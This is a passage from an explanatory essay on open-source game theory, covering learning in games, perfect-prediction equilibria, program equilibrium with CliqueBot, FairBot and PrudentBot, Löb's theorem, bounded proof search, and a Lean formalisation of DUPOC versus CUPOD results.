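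2. A machine with the oracle can compute the predictions that result from this prior.
3. A machine with the oracle can also compute a best response to those predictions, by the same kind of query as before. So the best response is in the set.

The 2016 paper claimed that this solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the paper's three authors, later wrote that its statement and proof of the solution were not fully correct, and they supplied a proof.

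Earlier results seemed to show that no solution could exist. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players can't learn to predict each other in games like matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her. With a tiny random amount added to every payoff, exact ties practically never happen, so the players stop randomising. Then they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also assign the missing probability of unfinished machines so that the two actions are worth exactly the same. I think this answers the objection but also shows how delicate the result is, since the ties come from the oracle rather than from anything the players have learned.

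Learning can also fail if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies, one who repeats heads, heads, tails forever and one who always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, so she wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each is almost certain that deviating from their own pattern would bring a payoff of 0 forever. Neither ever deviates, so neither finds out that this belief is false.

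The players can solve this problem by experimenting a little. In *Thompson sampling*, a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is close to best-responding approaches 1, even in a game they don't know, though they may still be wrong about situations that never come up.

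All these results require the players to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical but hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Players who predict themselves

The learners above are uncertain about everyone except themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues consider players who also predict their own future actions. Such a player has beliefs about whole worlds that contain both itself and the other players. Its actions can then be evidence about what similar players will do.

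Such a player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy because it expects the copy to act as it does. Meulemans and colleagues accept that this reasoning is evidential decision theory and argue that it is rational for players who are part of the world they predict.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player best-responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Self-predicting players provably converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Reflective oracles provide a way to construct such beliefs.

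Meulemans and colleagues derive players' expectation that others resemble them, rather than simply assuming it. A prior that favours worlds with short descriptions also favours worlds with similar players, because part of one player's description can be reused for the other. They prove that with such a prior, a player's own behaviour always carries some information about the rest of the world.

But some information may not be enough, because with the payoffs used here, cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff only if the players choose alike with probability above 5/7. Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two players always defect, each may believe that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself, and nothing in their experience would contradict this.

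### Perfect prediction as an assumption

Another approach assumes that players predict each other, without asking how, and works out what follows. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that if reason dictates an answer, all ideally rational players in the same position will find it. He called this way of thinking *superrationality*. In a symmetric game, superrational players know they will choose alike, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they cooperate, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In Chicken they swerve, because both do better than if neither swerves. The argument resembles one Anatol Rapoport made in 1966, and it doesn't apply to games in which the players' positions differ.

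Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends it to such games. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been true if someone had chosen differently. His method first finds each player's floor under pure-strategy simulation, which is the most she can guarantee herself with a single action. It then removes every outcome that gives some player less than her floor, recalculates the floors from the remaining outcomes, and repeats. If one outcome remains, it is the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*.

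In the Prisoner's Dilemma this takes two rounds:

| Round | Cooperating guarantees | Defecting guarantees | Outcomes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Both outcomes with a lone defector |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Mutual defection |

In the first round, a player who foresaw that she would be the lone cooperator would defect instead and get at least 1, so no rational player ends up in that position. In the second round, a player foresees mutual defection. If she had cooperated, the other player would have too, because the first round ruled out a lone cooperator. She would have got 3 instead of 1, so defecting is irrational and mutual cooperation is the only outcome left.

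Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium if players use only pure strategies and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. If the equilibrium exists, no other outcome is better for everyone, and in a symmetric game it matches Hofstadter's answer. But some games, such as Chicken, have no such equilibrium. Each driver can guarantee 2 by swerving, so the first round removes the crash. Once a crash is impossible, driving straight guarantees 4. No outcome gives both drivers 4, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes.

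Matching pennies has tied payoffs, and Fourny suggests breaking the ties by adding a little noise. The noise then decides who wins. Suppose the players bet 1.1 instead of 1 whenever the row player shows tails. Each player can guarantee a loss of no more than 1 by showing heads, so the first round removes both outcomes in which the row player shows tails, because one player loses 1.1 in each. The column player knows the row player must show heads, so he shows tails and wins. If the bet is instead 1.1 whenever the column player shows tails, the row player wins. In both cases the loser foresees the other's move and still doesn't switch to the winning side, reasoning that the other player would then have moved differently.

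An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) prove in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* that such games always have a related equilibrium if no player is indifferent between two outcomes. This equilibrium is unique, and no other outcome is better for every player. In the game between Alice and Bobble, suppose Bobble acts after Alice decides whether to trust it. If she foresaw a theft, she would walk out and Bobble would have nothing to steal. A theft that she foresees is therefore impossible, so Bobble cooperates and both get 25 without anyone paying for a simulation. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the approach to games in which players don't see every earlier move. These games also have at most one such equilibrium, but they may have none.

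### What would have happened otherwise

One objection is that neither player's choice depends on the other's. Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms both cooperate. If one had defected, nothing in the other room would have changed, so the other prisoner would still have cooperated and the defector would have received a payoff of 5. Nash equilibrium assumes this independence, and so does the causal decision theorist's case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

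Fourny, following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, replies that two events can depend on each other without either causing the other. He gives the example of entangled particles, where a different result for one would have meant a different result for the other, although no signal passes between them. Likewise, if a predictor would have been right whatever I chose, a different choice would have meant a different prediction. Fourny adds that the players don't have to predict each other perfectly, as long as both believe they do.

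I think this shows the assumption is coherent, but not that it is true of any particular pair of players. Fourny himself says the description of Newcomb's problem leaves open what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A perfect record of predictions doesn't settle this either, since it only covers choices people actually made. If only one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes in perfect prediction, she cooperates and gets 0 against an ordinary opponent, when she could have got 1 by defecting.

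For programs, one can determine whether an opponent's choice depends on the program it faces by changing that program so that it defects, running the game again, and seeing whether the opponent still cooperates. An opponent that always cooperates will still do so, as will an exact copy of the original program if it never reads the code it is facing. The opponent's choice changes only if its program makes that choice depend on the other program's code or behaviour.

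## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

The simplest way for a program to make its choice depend on its opponent is to compare its opponent's code with its own. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, took this idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He showed that this comparison is enough to sustain cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as many other outcomes.

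### The program game

Take an ordinary two-player game with payoffs u₁ and u₂. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program from an agreed set. Let run(p, q) be the action program p chooses when it receives the code of program q. If the row player submits p and the column player submits q, the row player gets

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

and U₂ gives the column player's payoff in the same way. A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set the definition out in roughly this form.

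Letting programs read each other's code only works if every program finishes against every other and returns an action. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a language without loops. His programs can compare texts, branch on the result and name an action or a list of probabilities, but they can't run each other, so they can't get stuck in an endless chain of simulations.

The set also includes constant programs, which ignore the opponent's code and always play the same action. Any pure equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when each player submits a constant program that plays their equilibrium action, because no program can do better against a fixed action than the best reply in the original game. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium in the program game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is no longer the only one.

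### CliqueBot

The copy-checking program of McAfee and Howard, which Tennenholtz also used, now usually goes by the name CliqueBot:

*If the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that player gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. This covers every possible deviation because CliqueBot doesn't examine what the other program does.

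Defecting still dominates cooperating in the original game. But a player who wants to defect against CliqueBot has to submit a different program, and CliqueBot then defects too.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

In game theory, a *folk theorem* shows that a wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. The name comes from a result about repeated games that many people knew before anyone published it. In those games, players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a deviator in later rounds. Programs that read each other's code can threaten punishment within a single round, because they can detect a deviation before they act.

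Tennenholtz proved that every pair of strategies, possibly mixed, that gives each player at least her minimax value is the outcome of some program equilibrium. He also proved that no program equilibrium gives a player less than her minimax value.

For the first half, both players submit the same program:

1. If the opponent's code is identical to mine, play my part of the target.
2. Otherwise, play the strategy that holds the opponent to her minimax value.

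The program also receives a label identifying the player it is acting for, so both players can submit the same text. If both submit it, the programs play the target. A player who submits anything else gets at most her minimax value, which is no more than she gets from the target, so she has no reason to deviate.

Tennenholtz states the second half but doesn't spell out a proof. For two players, it follows from the payoff floors described earlier. Suppose the row player gets less than v₁ in some program equilibrium. She could switch to a constant program that plays her safest mixture. The column player's program can read that mixture but not the action drawn from it, so the row player gets at least her floor under mixed-strategy simulation, which equals v₁. Switching would raise her payoff, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

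The target doesn't have to be fair. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the column player always cooperates, while the row player cooperates with probability 0.6 and defects otherwise. Their expected payoffs are:

- Row player: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8
- Column player: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

If the column player submits any other program, the row player's program always defects, and he gets at most 1. So he does best to accept 1.8. The row player could reduce his payoff further by cooperating only a third of the time. He would then expect exactly 1, his minimax value, and she would expect about 4.33.

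The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur. If two players aim for different outcomes, they submit programs with different texts and so punish each other. The punishment can also hurt the player who carries it out. In Chicken, the punishment is to drive straight, which causes a crash if the deviator drives straight too. A submitted program will carry out this punishment even when a human driver might swerve out of fear.

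### Why a commitment needs a condition

Reading code is only one way to make a commitment depend on someone else's. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats programs, lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements as *commitment devices* that players choose to act for them.

Unconditional commitments don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether only a Stackelberg leader can make one or both players can. My opponent will cooperate if he has publicly ruled out defecting and defect if he hasn't, whatever I have committed to, so I gain nothing by giving up the option to defect. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between unconditional and conditional commitments in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*.

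Kalai and colleagues illustrate the conditional kind with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. The spouses can also act for themselves. With the usual payoffs, the choices lead to these results:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperate | No lawyer, defect |
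|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperate** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **No lawyer, defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than any other choice, and it is strictly better if the other spouse hires one too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

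### Avoiding circular commitments

Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the commitments, so the commitments don't determine which one happens.

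The problem arises when a device conditions on the other player's *action*, which may depend on the action the device chooses. Kalai and colleagues require each device to condition on the other *device* instead. They list the devices available to each player and specify one pair of actions for every pair of devices, as in the table of lawyers. A shop can then promise to charge $50 less than the price its competitor has *posted*. If both shops post $500 and make this promise, both sell at $450. CliqueBot also meets this requirement, because it conditions on its opponent's text rather than the resulting action.

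Bastianello and Ismail keep commitments that condition on actions, and they give every player the worst payoff in the game when the commitments don't determine an outcome. In two-player games this leads to another folk theorem. With four or more players, however, it makes every outcome an equilibrium, because the others can choose commitments that leave any lone deviator without a consistent outcome. I take this as a warning about the whole subject, since a convention for handling undefined cases can be the only reason an outcome is an equilibrium.

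### What changes when commitment is voluntary

A space of commitment devices might offer a player only ways of being exploited, so an equilibrium could leave her worse off than in the original game. Kalai and colleagues therefore want commitment to be *voluntary*. Each player must be able to pick any action unconditionally, and the other player's device must not depend on which action she picked. In the lawyer example, a flexible lawyer can tell that the other spouse has no lawyer but not what that spouse will do.

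This privacy lets a player who declines to commit best-respond to whatever odds the other player's device uses, and so get at least her minimax value. Otherwise she would in effect face pure-strategy simulation, which is ruinous in matching pennies. A constant program in Tennenholtz's game has no such privacy, so it has to randomise when it runs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the voluntary version as one in which designers choose whether to make their agents open-source.

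Kalai and colleagues use voluntary devices to prove a folk theorem that covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. His programs randomise independently, which limits the payoffs they can achieve. In one example game, fighting is the dominant strategy. Each player gets 2 if both fight and 0 if neither does. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each independently fights with probability x, each expects 10x − 8x², which is at most 3.125. If they toss a shared coin to decide which one fights, each expects 5.

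The devices can replace that coin. Each player writes down 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the row player fights and the column player gives way, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. If one player picks her number by tossing a fair coin, the two results are equally likely whatever the other player writes, so when both do this, neither can change the odds. If one player submits a different kind of device, the other's device fights, and the deviator gets at most 2. The general proof uses the same idea with numbers between 0 and 1 and covers every payoff pair that a shared lottery can produce, as long as both players get at least their minimax values.

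This relies on a restriction that real programs might violate. The players make their random choices before the devices meet, so a program that could read its opponent's number might choose its own number to win the lottery. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from their space. In practice, the players would need sealed envelopes or a cryptographic equivalent. The paper suggests that each player publish a large number with either two or three prime factors, which nobody else can count until that player reveals them.

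### Contracts that refer to each other

Legal agreements can have the same circular structure as CliqueBot. Pennsylvania exempts some workers who live in other states from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. But a reciprocal agreement is defined as one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal agreements. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) shows how to write such contracts without leaving the key term undefined.

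The difficulty is that a contract that rewards copies of itself has to describe itself. If it quoted its own text in full, the quotation would have to contain the quotation, and so on. In the working paper of the same title, Peters and Szentes (2009) solve this by giving every possible text a Gödel number and starting from a template with a blank, x:

*Cooperate if the other contract is the text you get by taking text number x and writing x in its blank. Otherwise, defect.*

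Suppose this template is text number 500 and we write 500 in its blank. The finished contract then contains an instruction to take text number 500, which is the template, and write 500 in its blank. Following that instruction produces the finished contract, so the contract refers to its own text without quoting it. Two different contracts can refer to each other in the same way, which is useful when the parties have different obligations.

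Peters and Szentes also obtain a folk theorem when the players know each other's payoffs. When players have private information, their contracts can achieve less than a central authority that designs the rules for everyone. But the choice of a contract can also convey information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure buried with equal probability in one of three places. Two people have to meet there to dig it up. Each lives at a different one of the places and knows whether the treasure is at home, but they can't talk. Without commitments, they succeed at most two thirds of the time. With commitments, each can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays at home, or a "flexible" one, which goes to the other player's home if that player chose the stubborn device and to the third place if both are flexible. If each chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at home, they always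 find it.

### The trouble with exact copies

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call equilibria like this extremely fragile in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If someone from another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two programs defect against each other and get 1 each, although both programmers wanted cooperation. Oesterheld tells Filan in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space would be enough to cause this, as would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

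If there were only ten equally natural ways to write CliqueBot and each player picked one at random, their programs would match a tenth of the time. Each player's expected payoff would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, barely more than the 1 they would each get if both always defected.

Players who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office, who need to sign the same contract from a large pile and normally discuss which one to use. Such agreement is much harder when different people write the programs at different times, especially if the programs do more than play one simple game.

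A program could accept a list of variants, but no list covers every way of writing the same rule. A program also can't always check whether its opponent is equivalent to itself, because no program can decide this for all pairs of programs. Peters and Szentes point out that a contract in their language can state such a condition, but a court or a computer couldn't always apply it.

"Equivalent" is also harder to define than it looks. As Filan points out in the interview, two CliqueBots with different wording behave differently, since each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's. They follow the same rule, but the rule refers to the program that contains it.

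The literature suggests several things a better program should do:

- It should cooperate with copies of itself, and two copies should be in equilibrium.
- It should never cooperate with a program that defects against it, which Critch and colleagues call never being exploited.
- Its choice should depend on how its opponent acts and not on how someone wrote the code, so that people who have never met can write programs that cooperate.
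- It should always finish, in a reasonable time, even against an opponent that is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network.
- A small, harmless difference between two programs should cost their owners little.

CliqueBot runs quickly, cooperates with its copies and is never exploited, but it defects against any program whose source code differs from its own, even if the difference is small and the two programs behave identically. This flaw doesn't prevent a pair of CliqueBots from being a program equilibrium, which requires only that neither player can gain by changing her program while the other's stays fixed. Under that definition, switching to a near-copy written by a well-meaning stranger is just another unprofitable deviation.

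Oesterheld says in the interview that researchers have mostly left robustness as an intuition rather than formalising it. This is partly because the right response to a small difference isn't always clear. For example, it is hard to say how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 per cent of the time. FairBots, which try to establish by proof or simulation that their opponent will cooperate, at least base their choice on the opponent's behaviour rather than on how its code is written.

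## Can programs cooperate by proving facts about each other?

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of FairBot that relies on proofs:

*If Peano arithmetic proves that my opponent cooperates with me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Peano arithmetic (PA) is about whole numbers, but it can also prove facts about programs, because every program can be encoded as a number. As defined here, FairBot could search forever, because there is no last proof to check. Versions that stop at a certain proof length can run on a computer, and they give the same results if the limit is high enough.

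FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. If PA is sound, anything it proves is true, so FairBot is never exploited. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, and cooperates with CooperateBot, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot always cooperates.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. This seems to require an endless chain in which one proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, so both would fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

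The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write □X for "PA proves X". This is itself a statement about numbers, so PA can prove things about it. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement X,

if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

In words, if PA can prove that X would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove X.

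Löb's theorem is surprising because □X → X looks harmless. PA is sound, so if it proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, then the hypothesis is true. But by the theorem, PA can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true" only if it can also prove the hypothesis itself.

Gödel's theorem that PA can't prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let X be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □X → X amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

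Löb's theorem is most useful for statements that would become true if someone proved them. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. Cooperation between FairBots is like the cure, because a proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

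Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of the following lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is just FairBot's rule, applied to each program.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This follows from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). If PA proves that both cooperate, it also proves that each does.
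4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds it, and both get 3.

To see what happened to the regress, one has to look inside Löb's theorem. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if PA proves Ψ, then X". Peters and Szentes used a similar construction to write a contract that refers to its own text. The argument then runs as follows:

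1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then it also proves the equivalent statement □Ψ → X.
2. PA can verify any particular proof, so it proves □Ψ as well.
3. From these two statements, PA proves X.
4. If PA proves X, the FairBots find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. So if PA proves Ψ, then X is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to Ψ, and all of this reasoning is possible within PA. So PA proves Ψ.
6. By steps 1 to 3, PA therefore proves X.

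In this argument, we work out what would happen if a certain proof existed, and that is enough to construct the proof. The proof is finite, and we never follow one FairBot's search into the other's.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. PA would have to prove that if mutual defection is provable, both programs defect. But a FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

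Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, because a player could get more than 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, and no program can make that happen. Unlike CliqueBots, the two FairBots can have different source code and even use different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that the FairBots' axioms can even contradict each other. If one FairBot adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because the argument above needs only the axioms they share.

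### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot but could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, though it could be seen as decency. They give the deliberately silly example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. The researchers add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

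There is also a reason to exploit CooperateBot that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. A program that exploits CooperateBots might drive them out of a population, which Critch and colleagues note would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

PrudentBot cooperates if two statements are provable, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.
- PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. (PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.)

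The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. It doesn't exclude FairBot, but showing this requires the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, but it could also prove the opposite if it were inconsistent. The extra axiom in PA+1 rules this out. If PrudentBot used only PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

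Bringing DefectBot into a game between two other players helps a program tell FairBot from CooperateBot. To a program that provably cooperates with FairBot, the two look the same, because FairBot provably cooperates in return. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program can't both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only what it can prove about its opponent's action towards itself.

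The table shows the payoff to the program in each row against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in every column except CliqueBot's, where only an exact copy of CliqueBot gets 3.

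No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, and they consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one might meet.

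### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Suppose FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. The original argument no longer guarantees cooperation, because the proof that both programs cooperate might be longer than k. Raising k doesn't obviously help, since the programs must then prove facts about longer searches.

Critch proved that the limit isn't a problem if k is large enough. Write □ₙX for "there is a proof of X with at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Let f(k) be the length of proof available when the number is k. His theorem is that

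if it is provable that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it is provable that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold,

provided f(k) grows fast enough. For FairBot, f(k) is simply k.

The required growth is modest because the proof's main argument has a fixed length and works for every k, without stepping through the search. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes about log k digits. For example, a limit of a trillion characters takes only 40 binary digits to write.

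The argument also has to prove, within the system, that certain proofs exist, which takes more space than the proofs themselves. Let E(n) be the length needed to verify a proof of n characters within the system. Critch requires f(k) to eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in well-designed systems. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, so a limit of k characters is far more than enough.

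The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. If k is too small for the proof to fit, both FairBots defect.

The programs can cooperate even if their search limits and rules differ. Critch considers any program that cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and that raises its search limit when its opponent's code is longer. Two such programs cooperate as long as both limits are above some threshold. If E(n) is proportional to n, the increase only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

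### Defecting by default and cooperating by default

Critch and colleagues call FairBot with a limit of k characters DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

*If there is a proof of at most k characters that my opponent defects against me, defect. Otherwise, cooperate.*

CUPOD looks like the nicer program because it never exploits anyone. It defects only when it has proved that its opponent will defect. But it can be exploited if its limit is too low. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't fit a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. It finds a proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters.

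Yet for large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, while two DUPOCs cooperate. The reasoning about FairBots applies to CUPODs with defection in place of cooperation. If there were a short enough proof that both CUPODs defect, each would find it and defect, so its conclusion would be true. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists when k is large. The programs find it and get 1 each, although each would have cooperated if it had found no proof.

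A program's default action therefore matters less than which proof it searches for. DUPOCs cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, and CUPODs defect when they find a proof of defection. In each case the prediction is self-fulfilling, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the programs find the proof.

Critch and colleagues draw a lesson from this for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure that it will defect. If they then become more transparent to each other, each could become sure that the other will defect, which could lead to conflict. They suggest that such organisations should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

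Experts can also misjudge programs that try to prove conditional statements. One program in the 2022 paper, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrote that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that, with a high enough limit, it defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", whatever the opponent did. DIMCID would then defect, which makes its defection another self-fulfilling prediction.

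### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. There are four possibilities:

| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | DUPOC's action | CUPOD's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Cooperate | Defect |
| Succeeds | Fails | Cooperate | Cooperate |
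| Fails | Succeeds | Defect | Defect |
| Fails | Fails | Defect | Cooperate |

The first row is impossible, because each program would have proved something false. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the last row is correct for large k. Löb's theorem doesn't help show this, because neither program searches for a self-fulfilling prediction.

A symmetry argument looks more promising, but Critch and colleagues noticed a gap in it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. If the two searches are mirror images, they should either both succeed or both fail, which leaves only the last row. However, the swap leaves the programs' proof system unchanged. If that system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action might be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about the other. At some limits, one search could then succeed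 where the other fails.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof, which they call *transposition*, gives another valid proof of the same length.

A proof normally refers to a program by its code number, and swapping the action symbols wouldn't change that number. The argument therefore refers to each program by an expression that contains those symbols, so swapping them turns the expression for DUPOC into the one for CUPOD.

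A proof that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC then becomes, by transposition, an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. So the two searches succeed or fail together. They can't both succeed, so both fail, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

This holds for every limit k, including small ones. But Duclaux and colleagues claim it only for their own proof system. In a system that treats the actions differently, the transposition argument doesn't apply, and the question remains open.

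### What Lean checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The agents' mistakes don't threaten the results, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

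Lean's kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what they are supposed to mean. Anyone who relies on the results has to trust the kernel, Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions that Duclaux and colleagues added. The added definitions cover such things as the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action.

The largest part of the work, some 96,000 lines, concerns the effort needed to verify a proof within the system. The 2022 paper assumed that this effort is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate when k is large. But this result may be of little use for judging practical limits, because even without constant factors, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k is more than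 10³². A more efficient verification method could lower the value of k above which cooperation is guaranteed.

The formalisation also covers matches among twelve programs. Of the 78 pairs, including each program against itself, 69 have a proven outcome. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long it takes to prove that a search has failed.

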